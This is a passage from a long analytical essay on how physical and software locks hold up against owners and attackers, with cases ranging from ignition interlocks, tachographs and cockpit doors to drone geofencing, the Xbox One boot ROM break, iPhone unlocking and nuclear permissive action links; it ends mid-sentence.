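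Beck, Rauch and colleagues randomly assigned 1,387 repeat offenders in Maryland to either an interlock programme or the usual treatment (*Effects of ignition interlock license restrictions on drivers with multiple alcohol offenses*, 1999). The programme reduced the risk of another alcohol-related traffic offence in the first year by about 65%. Because assignment was random, the difference can't be explained by more responsible people choosing the interlock.

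Elder, Voas and colleagues found much the same in a 2011 review of 15 studies, *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes*. In the typical study, drivers with the device installed were rearrested for drink-driving 67% less often than comparable drivers. Once it was removed, their rearrest rate returned to about the same level as the comparable drivers' rate.

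The interlock had prevented drink-driving without changing the drivers' habits, so it has to stay in place as long as the danger lasts. Courts, however, usually order it for a fixed period. The reviewers also warned that few offenders took part in these programmes, which limits the overall effect on crashes.

A driver can beat an interlock by borrowing another car, but he can't do much to the device itself without leaving evidence that somebody will look at, and he could lose his licence as a result. A pickup owner who buys a delete tune, by contrast, may never have his exhaust inspected. The interlock also has to resist only a few thousand people at a time in a typical state, all known to the authorities, so the market for tools to defeat it is much smaller.

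### Lorry drivers and their logbooks

A tachograph records a lorry's speed and its driver's working hours so inspectors can catch drivers who haven't rested. The driver may want to work longer for more pay, and the employer who owns the lorry may want the delivery made, so both can have a reason to tamper with the tachograph.

In a 1998 survey of 1,060 convictions of drivers and operators for tachograph offences, about 70% of the offences exploited weak procedures. For example, two drivers would meet halfway and swap lorries, each with a fresh paper chart, so that the records hid how long each had been driving. About 20% interfered with the power or signals going to the tachograph, and only 6% with the instrument itself. These figures cover only people who were caught, so they probably understate the more skilful methods.

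Europe then replaced paper charts with digital tachographs and a smartcard for each driver. Anderson warned in *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* that the planned system would be extremely vulnerable to mass forgery of the cards and to manipulation of the wider system. A more secure tachograph could do little about the largest group of offences, because a genuine device can record a real journey under the wrong driver's name.

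The tachograph's designers put much of their effort into tamper evidence. The 2002 European rules (Official Journal of the European Communities, 2002) require the device to record power cuts, errors in the motion data and attempted security breaches. Newer models also compare the usual motion signal with a second one, such as a signal from the anti-lock brakes. Transport Engineer's *Do you feel lucky* quotes an expert who says this makes fraud easier to detect. Investigators can also check the lorry itself. If its parts wear out too early for the recorded mileage, it has probably travelled further than the tachograph shows.

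None of this physically stops a tired driver from driving. Like the interlock, it works if an inspector reads the record and the operator has something to lose.

### Owners with a good reason

The owners discussed so far wanted to do something that endangers other people, but many owners only want their machine to work. A farmer whose tractor stops during the harvest can lose part of the crop while he waits for a dealer with the right software, and he may reasonably ask why he can't use that software himself. Supporters of a "right to repair" want manufacturers to give owners and independent garages the tools and information they need.

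In February 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed that farmers may temporarily take a diesel engine out of its certified state to repair it, provided they restore that state before using the machine again. On 1 July it said that manufacturers must give Americans the same service and repair information they give their own branded service centres, including for exhaust-fluid systems (EPA, 2026).

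Manufacturers reply that repairs can be dangerous in the wrong hands, and that attackers can use any opening left for repairers. Some of this is self-interested, since locking out independent garages brings work to dealers. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade body, welcomed the White House memorandum's protection of "automotive intellectual property and confidential business information" in its *Statement on White House Freedom to Fix Memorandum* (2026). In its 2021 report *Nixing the Fix*, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, found "scant evidence" for manufacturers' reasons for restricting repairs.

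But the security argument is sometimes right. Massachusetts voters approved a law in 2020 that would open cars' wireless data to independent garages. In June 2023 the federal road-safety regulator warned that a malicious person could use this access to send commands to many vehicles remotely. Two months later it accepted that carmakers could comply through a short-range connection such as Bluetooth, which would let a mechanic beside the car repair it without exposing it to a stranger in another country. The safety objection was to remote access, so it did not justify excluding independent mechanics.

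The diesel trucks are a harder case for the owners' side. Pollution controls do break down, and some owners probably deleted them after repeated repair bills. But about half of the deleted trucks in the EPA's count were no more than three years old, so worn-out parts are unlikely to explain most of the tampering. Software that lets a farmer reset an exhaust system after a repair might also help him run the tractor without one. Regulators can allow the repair and forbid the deletion, but a lock that can't distinguish between them will either block both or permit both, so someone has to check the finished machine.

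### Patients who unlocked their insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin throughout the day, and too much or too little can kill them. In the mid-2010s, some patients wrote software that read their glucose sensor and adjusted their insulin pump automatically, before they could buy a system that did this. The software needed a pump that would accept its commands, and certain old Medtronic models did because their radio link was poorly protected. Patients looked for these models second-hand because of the flaw.

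The same flaw could have let a stranger nearby change someone's dose. In June 2019 Medtronic recalled the pumps, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned patients to switch to better-protected models. The FDA said about 4,000 American patients might be using the vulnerable pumps, but it knew of no confirmed case of an attacker harming anyone. Home-made treatment was also dangerous. A month earlier, the FDA had reported an insulin overdose in a patient using an unauthorised system.

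Later evidence favoured the patients. In *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022), Burnside, Lewis and colleagues randomly assigned 97 children and adults either to a system using patient-developed software or to a pump and sensor without automatic control. After 24 weeks, the group using the software spent 14 percentage points more of the day in the target glucose range than the other group, a difference of over three hours. No one in either group had severe low blood sugar. The trial had medical supervision and did not use the old Medtronic pumps, so it supports the software more than it supports exploiting a flaw to run it. In 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, an automated insulin system that grew out of the patients' work.

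A patient who modifies his own pump mostly risks his own health, while a driver who disables his truck's emissions controls pollutes other people's air. The patient therefore has a stronger claim to decide for himself. He still needs protection from strangers, but a pump can provide that by accepting commands only from devices he has approved. Medtronic's old pumps left the radio link open to everyone, and the recall closed it to the patient's software as well. A key controlled by the patient would have blocked strangers without blocking his own software.

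## What do locks and software checks achieve in aviation?

Airlines, unlike the owners of diesel pickups, usually want the locks on their aircraft to work. Regulators and licensed engineers also check an airliner throughout its life. Even so, the cockpit door lock helped the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 kill the other 149 people on board in 2015.

### The cockpit door

After hijackers took over four American airliners on 11 September 2001, regulators required stronger cockpit doors. The door of a large passenger aircraft must now resist small-arms fire, grenade shrapnel and forced entry, and either pilot must be able to lock and unlock it from their seat. BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the French investigators' report on the crash of Germanwings flight 9525, explains how that Airbus A320's door worked.

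Crew members outside the cockpit use a keypad, entering an ordinary code to ask to come in or an emergency code in case the pilots have collapsed. The pilots have a camera view of the entrance and a switch marked UNLOCK, NORM and LOCK.

| Code entered outside | If the pilot does nothing | If the pilot selects LOCK |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Buzzer sounds for one second and the door stays locked | Keypad stops working for five minutes |
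| Emergency | Buzzer sounds for 15 seconds, then the door unlocks for five seconds | Keypad stops working for five minutes |

The emergency code therefore works only if nobody in the cockpit objects. This makes sense if a hijacker has forced a flight attendant to reveal the code. But the pilot can keep everyone out indefinitely by selecting LOCK again, which restarts the five minutes each time.

### Germanwings 9525

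On 24 March 2015, the captain of a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit while the aircraft was cruising at 38,000 feet. Half a minute later, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. About four minutes after the captain had left, someone outside asked to come in. The co-pilot did not respond to the buzzer, the intercom, the knocking or the air traffic controllers. The cockpit recorder picked up violent blows on the door, starting 96 seconds before the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps. All 150 people on board died.

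A safe protects its contents if it delays a burglar until the guards arrive. On this flight, the door instead delayed the crew outside, who were in the guards' position. It kept them out for the roughly six and a half minutes between the first request to enter and the crash.

BEA found that the rule-makers for cockpit doors had assumed an attacker would come from outside the cockpit. They had allowed for a pilot falling ill, but had not fully considered a pilot who was himself the threat. There had already been a warning in November 2013, when the captain of a LAM Mozambique Airlines flight was alone in the cockpit while the plane was set to descend to the ground and others knocked to get in. All 33 people on board died.

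The door helped these insiders misuse access they legitimately had, but pilots had crashed aircraft before such doors existed. In 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately flew his aircraft into the ground with his co-pilot beside him. In 1999 an EgyptAir captain got back into the cockpit during a dive but could not save the aircraft, because the relief co-pilot kept pushing the nose down. A weaker door would not have guaranteed a rescue on the Germanwings flight, but it would have given the captain a chance, perhaps a good one, because the autopilot was still flying a steady descent.

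A cockpit lock that always admitted the captain would have helped on the Germanwings flight, but it would have endangered a JetBlue flight in 2012. The captain of that flight became incoherent, left the cockpit and then tried to get back in with his code. The co-pilot kept control of the aircraft, and passengers restrained the captain.

BEA considered several such designs. Pilots could open the door with a fingerprint, or carry a key when they left the cockpit. Airlines could move the door behind a lavatory, so that pilots would not need to leave the protected area. BEA concluded that every option either weakened security or added cost with little security benefit. It observed that a door "cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." It considered hijacking the greater threat and recommended no change to the door.

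BEA's eleven recommendations instead concerned pilots' health, medical confidentiality and loss of income. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor had diagnosed possible psychosis in the co-pilot and recommended hospital treatment. Neither the doctors nor the co-pilot told the airline or the aviation authorities. He probably feared losing his licence, and he had borrowed about €41,000 to pay for his training. BEA wanted pilots to have less to lose by admitting they were ill, and doctors to have clearer rules on when to report a danger to the public.

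*Impact of Security Measures on Safety*, a 2025 study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), rates the locked cockpit door's effect on safety as "high negative", partly because of past accidents, but says that this must be balanced against its large security benefit. That is hard to do, because investigators can count the people who died in accidents involving locked doors, but nobody can count the hijackings the doors prevented. The case for keeping the door is still strong, since almost every passenger is a stranger to the crew and very few pilots want to crash. But while the door protects against outsiders, it also makes the airline depend more heavily on whoever is in the cockpit.

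### Did the two-person rule last?

Three days after the Germanwings crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot went to the lavatory, a flight attendant would wait in the cockpit, without taking the pilot's seat, and could open the door in an emergency. BEA thought a second person might also discourage a suicidal pilot. But it warned that the rule could not remove the danger, since pilots had deliberately crashed aircraft with a colleague beside them. It also warned that the rule let one more person into the cockpit.

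The recommendation lasted little more than a year. In July 2016 EASA told airlines to assess the risks and decide for themselves, as the Flight Safety Foundation reported.

A later emergency over Spain helped bring the recommendation back. According to the Spanish Civil Aviation Accident and Incident Investigation Commission's *Incident occurred on 17 February 2024 to aircraft Airbus A321, registration D-AISO* (2024), a Lufthansa co-pilot became incapacitated 36 seconds after the captain left for the lavatory. He pressed hard on a rudder pedal and accidentally switched off one of the flight-control computers, but the autopilot kept flying. Controllers called three times without an answer. When the captain returned, he tried the ordinary door code, got no response, and then used the emergency code. The co-pilot managed to open the door by hand before the emergency code's timer ran out. By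 the time the captain took control, the aircraft had flown for about ten minutes with 205 people aboard and no working pilot at the controls.

In this case the emergency code worked as intended, but a second person could have opened the door and called for help at once. The Spanish investigators recommended that EASA act, and in May 2026 it made two people in the cockpit its preferred approach again. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) says that experience in countries that require this, including the United States, China and Japan, has not revealed risks greater than that of a pilot being locked out. EASA's recommendation is still not binding in Europe, and national authorities may let an airline do without it if the airline documents an equally safe alternative.

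### A second barrier for American aircraft

Even a strong cockpit door gives no protection while it is open, and pilots have to open it for meals and lavatory breaks. In 2023 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore required new passenger airliners to have a second barrier between the cabin and the cockpit door. The crew must close and lock this barrier before opening the cockpit door in flight. The FAA estimated that buying and installing one would cost $35,000.

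The barrier must delay an intruder for at least five seconds, which should give the crew time to shut the cockpit door. Like the 15-minute rating of a safe, this is a modest requirement that testers can check. The barrier does not protect against a pilot who is already inside the cockpit. BEA described an airline that used a similar panel and concluded that the panel would not have prevented the Germanwings crash.

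The rule was due to take effect in August 2025, but the FAA postponed it for a year. Airlines had asked for a two-year delay because the agency had not yet certified any barrier, Shepardson reported for Reuters. According to the aviation magazine Airways, the rule has applied since 25 August 2026 to aircraft built after 25 August 2025. The FAA recently refused to exempt the Embraer 170 and 175, two regional jets. One operator, Horizon Air, had asked for another year after Embraer told it the certified barrier would not fit its aircraft (Air Data News' *Horizon Air seeks deadline extension for cockpit barrier rule* (2026)).

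Airlines do not have to add barriers to older aircraft, so most of the fleet can fly without one. ALPA's *Flight Deck Barriers Are Critical for Security*, a pilots' union page, says the law gives the FAA three years from its report to Congress to require barriers on those aircraft too. Cargo aircraft are not required to have the reinforced door, although they sometimes carry people other than the crew.

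### Software as an aircraft part

Aviation engineers manage much of an airliner's software the way they manage a pump or a valve. Each version has a part number, and the airline keeps a record of which aircraft carry it.

A manufacturer can digitally sign each new version of its software, as a phone maker does for secure boot, and the airline checks the signature to make sure nobody altered the file on the way. A mechanic then loads the software with the aircraft on the ground, and the receiving computer checks that the file is complete and suits the hardware. The mechanic compares the installed part number with the approved list for that aircraft and records the work. Someone with the proper authority must certify the work before the aircraft flies again.

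The signature gives protection only at the stages where somebody checks it. On many older aircraft, the receiving computer relies on a check number that, like the one on a car's internal network, catches only accidental errors. These aircraft therefore depend on keeping unauthorised people away from the loading equipment. European rules require staff to challenge anyone who tries to board an aircraft without permission, and to take extra precautions, such as seals and locks, when it is parked outside the most secure areas. The EASA researchers found that these measures help to keep the aircraft's systems intact. The measures also make collisions more likely, because they involve moving steps and vehicles around a parked aircraft.

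Two matching standards, DO-326A in the United States and ED-202A in Europe, describe how manufacturers should consider deliberate electronic interference when they design an aircraft. The manufacturer identifies the ways into each system, works out what an attacker could do through them, and adds more protection where the consequences would be worse. It therefore takes stronger measures against an attack that could affect the flight controls than against one that could only disable the seat-back screens. Companion standards cover aircraft in service. DO-326A and ED-202A set out a process but do not specify how difficult an attack must be.

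European certification rules have required this kind of protection in new large aircraft designs since 2021, and EASA accepts the two standards' methods as a way to comply. Newer rules, known as Part-IS, have applied to design and production companies since October 2025 and to airlines and maintenance companies since February 2026. They require each company to manage its information-security risks, detect incidents and report serious ones. In the United States, the FAA has imposed security conditions on individual aircraft designs, and in August 2024 it proposed a general rule.

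The signature on a software update matters most against someone who wants to corrupt the update before it reaches the airline, because one altered file could spread to a whole fleet. A mechanic comparing part numbers would probably not notice the change. The signature also prevents a dishonest mechanic from signing software of his own. But he may still be able to install the wrong approved version or damage the equipment, and inspections and a second person's checks offer more protection against that. He also has more to lose if he knows that the record will carry his name.

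A signature cannot show that software is safe. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Checking where that software came from would not have prevented the crashes, because it came from the manufacturer.

Traceability was useful in November 2025, when Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer on about 6,000 A320-family aircraft. Airlines knew which aircraft had the affected software version and corrected most of them within days, usually by reinstalling the previous version. A lock that prevents the installation of older software, as some phones have, would have blocked this repair unless engineers had an authorised way around it.

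### Drones that refused to fly

Consumer drones have none of this supervision, and their owners can tamper with them in private, as the owners of diesel pickups do.

In 2013, DJI, the largest drone maker, introduced software limits on where its drones could fly. The drone found its position by satellite and compared it with a map of restricted areas, a method called geofencing. It would not enter a restricted area even if the pilot tried to fly it there (Fortune, 2015). DJI was then working with a mapping company to add temporary restrictions, such as those around sports stadiums during events.

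Owners soon found ways around the limits. Some used modified software that ignored the map, and others interfered with the satellite signal so that the drone could not determine its location. Hobbyists shared some of these methods and small companies sold others. The limits also affected honest pilots, who might have to ask DJI to unlock the drone even when they had official permission to fly near an airport.

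In January 2025 DJI stopped enforcing its no-fly zones in the United States, a change it had begun in Europe a year earlier. Its app now shows the FAA's restricted areas and warns pilots who fly near them, but the software no longer stops the drone from entering. DJI (2025) said it had created the limits voluntarily when drones were new and there were few rules. Regulators now publish their own maps and enforce their own rules, and DJI argued that responsibility should rest with the pilot.

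DJI also said that the system had "always been an educational – not an enforcement – tool", in a statement quoted by Newsshooter. That may have been its purpose, but a drone that won't fly into an area enforces the limit on anyone who hasn't found a way around it. heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* raised another possible motive, that American restrictions on DJI's products had made it less willing to help protect American airspace. The article found no proof, and the earlier change in Europe makes this less likely to be the main explanation.

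Critics pointed to the timing. Hunterbrook, a news outlet with an investment affiliate, noted in *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* that a DJI drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over California days before. The collision shows how much harm a careless pilot can do, but it is weak evidence for the old limits because they were still in place when it happened.

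### Tracing the pilot instead

DJI's argument relies partly on remote identification, which works like a number plate transmitted by radio. American rules require most drones that need registration to broadcast an identifying number and their position during flight. Drones with built-in equipment also broadcast the position of the pilot's controls. The police can use that position to find the pilot, and the FAA can match the number to a registered owner.

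Remote identification does not stop a drone from entering a restricted area, so it doesn't help if the first flight does the damage. It also works only if someone nearby is receiving the signal and can act on it. However, it covers dangerous flying anywhere, including places no map marks as restricted, and it doesn't hold up a pilot who has permission.

The change probably most affects people who see a warning and carry on. The old limits would have stopped many of them, but now only the fear of being traced might. A pilot who didn't know about the restriction may turn back when he sees the warning. A determined attacker could have bought a way around the old limits, and he can also disable the transmitter or build a drone without one. Because attackers may try to disable the identification equipment, the FAA requires manufacturers to make it hard to tamper with. If an attacker does disable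 it, an airport needs radar, cameras or another way to detect the drone.

Hunterbrook warned that hundreds of sensitive sites might now have to buy their own defences against drones. DJI's limits had given these sites some free protection. Equipment that detects or stops drones is expensive, and the EASA researchers caution that some of it could interfere with navigation systems, including those of the aircraft it is meant to protect.

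## Do locked phones and consoles keep out determined attackers?

Like a pickup owner who wants to remove his exhaust filter, a console owner who wants to play pirated games can work on the machine at home, fail as often as he likes, and buy tools from people with more skill. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019), the Microsoft engineer Tony Chen said that people had modified every earlier games console for piracy.

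Microsoft's Xbox One was much harder to break. It went on sale in November 2013, and nobody publicly defeated its deepest protection until March 2026.

### A lock worth ten games

Console makers sell consoles at a loss and earn the money back on games, so widespread piracy could ruin them. According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an account of another talk by Chen, Microsoft wanted breaking a console to cost more than the price of ten games, or about $600. Few owners would pay that much to avoid buying games.

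The $600 cost can deter attackers only if it applies to each console. If it applies only to the first break, a seller of ready-made tools could spread it over thousands of customers.

Chen's team assumed that the owner would tamper with anything he could reach, including the disc drive, the memory and the wiring. They trusted only the main processor chip, because its parts were too small for anyone to alter cheaply. They knew that a chip laboratory could still attack it, but didn't expect a gamer to spend thousands of dollars on the equipment.

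Secure boot on the Xbox One begins with a small program built permanently into the console's chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* puts the program at about 19 kilobytes, short enough for engineers to review very thoroughly. It pauses for random lengths of time so that an attacker can't easily tell what it is doing at a given moment. If the console detects someone manipulating its voltage, it blows fuses in its own circuits and never works again, as Branscombe (2020) reported in *Azure's Hardware Security Feature Takes Cues from Xbox One*.

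Microsoft expected attackers to get through some of the Xbox One's later software, and designed it to limit what they would gain. Apps, the operating system and the hypervisor (the program that keeps the others apart) each had separate protection. The keys also changed between versions, so someone who broke one version couldn't use it to decrypt or run later updates and games, according to the summary of a conference talk in Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026).

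In 2024, two researchers released a method of taking over the part of the Xbox system that runs apps. The method didn't allow piracy because games run in a separate part, De Meo explains in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*. Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) reports that Microsoft then fixed the flaw and withdrew the app that the method used.

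### Giving hobbyists what they wanted

Some people break into consoles to run their own programs, especially emulators, which let one machine play games written for another. Microsoft gave them a legal way to run their own programs through a developer mode that Xbox One owners could switch on at home, as SiliconANGLE's *Xbox Dev Mode turns your retail Xbox One into a dev kit* (2016) reported at its launch. The mode cost $20, according to Input's *Microsoft almost killed one of Xbox's best features*.

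Kotaku's *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* reports the argument that developer mode probably removed most people's reason to attack the console. That can't fully explain why the console went unhacked for so long, because the mode arrived more than two years after the console. The mode also offered nothing to pirates, since a console in developer mode can't play retail games, according to Microsoft's *Xbox Developer Mode activation*.

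Developer mode may still have helped indirectly. The people with the skill to find flaws are often hobbyists, and pirates can use what they publish. If developer mode satisfied the hobbyists, they would have published fewer flaws for pirates to use.

Sony's PlayStation 4 came out at about the same time as the Xbox One. Kotaku says hackers had broken it by 2016, although Chen still described it as secure against piracy in 2019. It also sold twice as many units, so a successful attack on it would have had more users. The Xbox One may therefore have lasted so long partly because attackers had little interest in it, and there is no good way to separate that effect from the quality of its lock.

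### The break in 2026

In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed that he could take complete control of a 2013 Xbox One. He disturbed the power supply to its chip at two precise moments during start-up, which made the chip skip part of its protection. Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* notes that both disturbances had to work together.

Semiconductor Engineering reports that each of the two steps succeeded about 1% of the time, so both succeeded in roughly one restart in 10,000. Finding the right timing took between 100,000 and several million attempts, but Gaasedelen's equipment restarted the console automatically. If each restart took two seconds (a figure assumed for illustration), a million would take 23 days. Most of the human effort went into building instruments to show what the chip was doing.

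The flaw is in the boot ROM, the permanent program that starts the console, so Microsoft can't repair it with an update. Microsoft had made every later layer replaceable, but those layers all depended on the boot ROM. "If we compromise the boot ROM, we compromise everything," Gaasedelen said in a talk quoted by Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived Xbox One receives its first major hack* (2026).

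The attack works only on the 2013 model, not on the later Xbox One S and One X. It also requires an owner to modify the circuit board, which will put most people off. TechSpot mentions speculation that someone could build a chip to automate the work. That would lower the cost of hacking each console, which Microsoft had wanted to keep above $600.

### Were twelve years enough?

The Xbox One's lock lasted long enough for Microsoft's purpose. Microsoft had stopped making every version of the console by the end of 2020, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Microsoft says all Xbox One consoles were discontinued in 2020*. The lock lasted the whole time the console was on sale and for more than five years afterwards. A pirate who gets into a 2013 console now can do little damage to sales that Microsoft made years ago.

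Twelve years of protection would not have been enough for a weapon, because a weapon stays dangerous after its maker releases a new model. Nobody could have promised twelve years in advance, either. When Chen gave his talk in 2019, he could point to almost six years without a breach, but that was little evidence that the console would last another six. The twelve-year figure also covers only public attacks. TechSpot calls Gaasedelen's the first *public* and reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences, and someone could have found an earlier one and kept it quiet.

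### The San Bernardino iPhone

Phones hold more valuable secrets than consoles do, and some of the people who want those secrets have government funding. On 2 December 2015 a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people. The next day the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) seized an iPhone 5c that one of the attackers, Syed Rizwan Farook, had used for work.

A four-digit code has only 10,000 possible values, so the phone's protection came from limiting guesses. After several wrong codes the phone made the user wait, and after ten it could erase its data. The FBI wanted Apple to write software that would remove these limits. Apple refused, and in February 2016 the government got a court order. James Comey, the FBI's director, told Congress that the bureau couldn't unlock the phone by itself.

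On 21 March, the day before a court hearing, the government announced that an outside party had shown it a possible way to unlock the phone. The FBI had the data a week later.

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements Concerning its Capabilities* (2018) found that Comey's statements about the FBI's ability to open the phone were true when he made them, although many people suspected that the FBI had been able to open it all along. It also found that the FBI had not asked everyone who might help. The head of one specialist unit began contacting suppliers only after a meeting on 11 February, two days after Comey first testified. He already knew that one supplier, after many months of work, was almost 90% of the way to a solution.

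The chief of the unit responsible for opening the phone "was definitely not happy" that the case against Apple could no longer go forward, according to the colleague who had found the supplier. The Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed by poor FBI communication* (2018) reports that a senior official said the FBI had regarded the phone as "the poster child case" for winning access to encrypted devices. This suggests that "we can't get in" is weak evidence of a lock's strength when the speaker has a reason to want a different solution, though it doesn't show that anyone lied.

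The supplier was Azimuth Security, a small Australian firm that charged $900,000, according to The Next Web's *We finally know how the FBI unlocked the San Bernardino shooter's iPhone* (2021), which draws on Washington Post reporting. Azimuth combined several software flaws so that it could try every passcode without the phone erasing itself. The phone contained no useful information about the attack.

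Azimuth's method did not last long. One of the flaws it relied on was in software from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Mozilla fixed it about a month after the FBI got in, without knowing anyone had used it, as BGR's *The True Story Of How The FBI Cracked The San Bernardino Shooter's iPhone* recounts.

### Under $100 in parts

Some experts had instead suggested resetting the phone's count of wrong guesses by working on its memory chip. Comey told reporters that this didn't work. Six months later Sergei Skorobogatov, the Cambridge researcher who had read Actel's chip from the faint light it gave off, got the method to work. In *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (Skorobogatov, 2016), he put the cost of parts at under $100.

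His method allowed six guesses every 90 seconds, so trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take about 40 hours. With extra copies of the memory, he could halve that time. At the faster rate, a six-digit code would take up to about three months.

| Type of code | Possible codes | Longest search at six guesses per 45 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 10,000 | 21 hours |
| Six digits | 1,000,000 | 87 days |
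| Eight random lower-case letters and digits | 2.8 trillion | About 670,000 years |

The last row, calculated from Skorobogatov's guessing rate, shows how well a good code can protect a phone even after someone has removed the limit on guesses. This protection holds only while each guess has to go through the phone's own processor. He recommended eight-character codes but noted that an attacker with direct access to the chip could cut the waiting time between guesses.

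Skorobogatov's result shows that $900,000 was far from the minimum cost of opening an iPhone 5c. But the 9,000-fold difference overstates how much the FBI could have saved, because the $100 doesn't include his time or his rare skills. His method also risked damaging the phone, which in this case was evidence, whereas Azimuth had tested its tool on a dozen phones.

### Forensic firms and spyware

Police forces can now subscribe to products from forensic companies such as the Israeli firm Cellebrite, instead of commissioning a special tool for every difficult phone. After a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, the FBI got into the gunman's fairly new Samsung phone within two days. Bloomberg reported that unlocking the phone took 40 minutes once Cellebrite had supplied unreleased software.

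These products don't open every phone. Cellebrite documents from April 2024, which the news site 404 Media obtained, showed that the firm could not yet unlock iPhones running what was then the latest version of iOS. A leaked Cellebrite briefing from October 2025 listed several generations of Google's Pixel phones as accessible when they ran Google's standard software, but not when they ran an up-to-date copy of GrapheneOS, a more heavily protected version of Android. The hardware was the same, so whether the police got in could depend on which software the owner had chosen.

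Once the owner has entered the code after switching a phone on, the phone keeps some of its keys in memory, where a forensic tool may be able to use them. Since late 2024, iPhones have restarted themselves after about three days without being unlocked, which clears those keys. Google added a similar feature to Android in 2025. Police can therefore no longer leave a phone switched on for months and expect the keys to still be in memory when a newer tool becomes available.

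Spyware sellers offer more powerful attacks, because their customers don't need to have the phone. The most expensive attacks don't require the victim to click on a link. In 2024 Crowdfense, a company that buys such attacks to resell to governments, was offering $5 million to $7 million for one that worked on iPhones. Its highest offer in 2019 had been $3 million. The rise suggests that phones had become harder to break into, although greater demand from governments would also push up the price.

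An attack method priced in the millions can cost much less per victim. Evidence in WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, showed that NSO had charged European governments a standard price of $7 million to spy on 15 phones at a time. That is about $467,000 per phone, and less per person if a customer switched targets. WhatsApp said that NSO's spyware had targeted about 1,400 of its users in 2019. If one $7 million method had been used against all of them, it would have cost $5,000 per person.

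Hardly anyone would spend $5,000 to read a stranger's messages, but that is a small sum for a government that wants to watch a journalist or a rival politician.

### Making exploits more expensive

Many of these attacks rely on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes part of the phone's memory that it shouldn't. In September 2025 Apple introduced a defence called Memory Integrity Enforcement with the iPhone 17. The chip attaches a secret tag to each block of memory, and the phone stops any program that tries to use a block without the matching tag.

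Apple tested the new protection against attacks that spyware sellers had used in earlier years, and said its researchers could not rebuild any of them to get around it. This is good evidence that old methods will fail, but the researchers worked for Apple and started from known attacks. Apple said the change would make spyware much more expensive and difficult to develop, but did not say it would make spyware impossible.

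Tags also don't protect against other kinds of mistakes, such as a badly designed rule that a program follows correctly. Older iPhones don't have the new chip, so spyware customers may have to pay more to attack the latest model but may pay the same as before to attack a five-year-old phone.

Apple has also tried to outbid the spyware trade for information about flaws. In October 2025 it doubled its top reward for reporting one to $2 million, with bonuses that could raise the total above $5 million. Apple then repairs the reported flaw on every phone that installs the update.

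### Why thieves still steal locked phones

A street thief usually wants to sell the phone, not read the data on it. In September 2013, Apple introduced Activation Lock, which ties an iPhone to its owner's account. Even if a thief erases the phone, it won't work again without the owner's password.

New York's attorney general published early results in 2014, comparing the six months after the change with the six months before. Robberies of iPhones fell by 38% in San Francisco and 24% in London, while robberies of popular Samsung phones, which did not yet have such a lock, rose by 12% in San Francisco and 3% in London. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between General Motors cars and their competitors, because some thieves may have switched brands, and six months is a short time. But a general fall in street crime would not explain why iPhone robberies fell while Samsung robberies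 rose.

Phone theft has continued. In October 2025 London's Metropolitan Police said they had broken up a gang suspected of sending up to 40,000 stolen phones to China in a year, perhaps 40% of phones stolen in the city. Street thieves were getting up to £300 per phone.

Exporting a stolen phone avoids the block that British networks place on handsets reported stolen, but it does not remove Activation Lock, so dealers have to find another way to make money from it. Some send the owner a fake message from Apple asking for the password. Others break the phone up for its screen, cameras and circuit boards. In 2024 Apple extended the lock to some of these parts, so a repaired iPhone can detect a component from a locked one and restrict its use.

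Thieves have also bypassed the lock by watching someone type the code in a bar and then stealing the phone. With the code, they could change the account password and lock the owner out. In January 2024, Apple added an optional one-hour delay on such changes when the phone is away from familiar places, which gives the owner time to report the theft.

The lock on a modern phone is now too expensive to break for a street thief and almost anyone else who finds or steals one. A police force with a forensic contract can still get into many models, and so can a government that can afford spyware. A thief can also profit without breaking the lock, because snatching a phone takes only a few seconds and selling its parts can bring in enough to make the theft worthwhile.

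## Can a weapon be made unusable without its code?

Many American nuclear weapons have a permissive action link (PAL), a device that stops anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. They have one because someone who steals a nuclear weapon, unlike a phone thief who can still sell the screen of a locked phone, may want only to set it off, and one success would be a catastrophe. A PAL comes closer to a guarantee than any lock on a car, phone or console, although much of its strength comes from things outside the weapon.

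### Bombs on other countries' runways

By about 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe. At some airfields, allied pilots sat ready to take off in aircraft loaded with American bombs. An inspection team asked the American sentry at one German airfield what he would do if a pilot decided to leave without permission. The sentry, who was 18 and had a carbine, said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist on the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

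According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to fit PALs. In June 1962, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* ordered locks for all the weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those American troops held. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, estimated that this would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

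Wiesner listed four things such a lock might do, from the easiest to the hardest:

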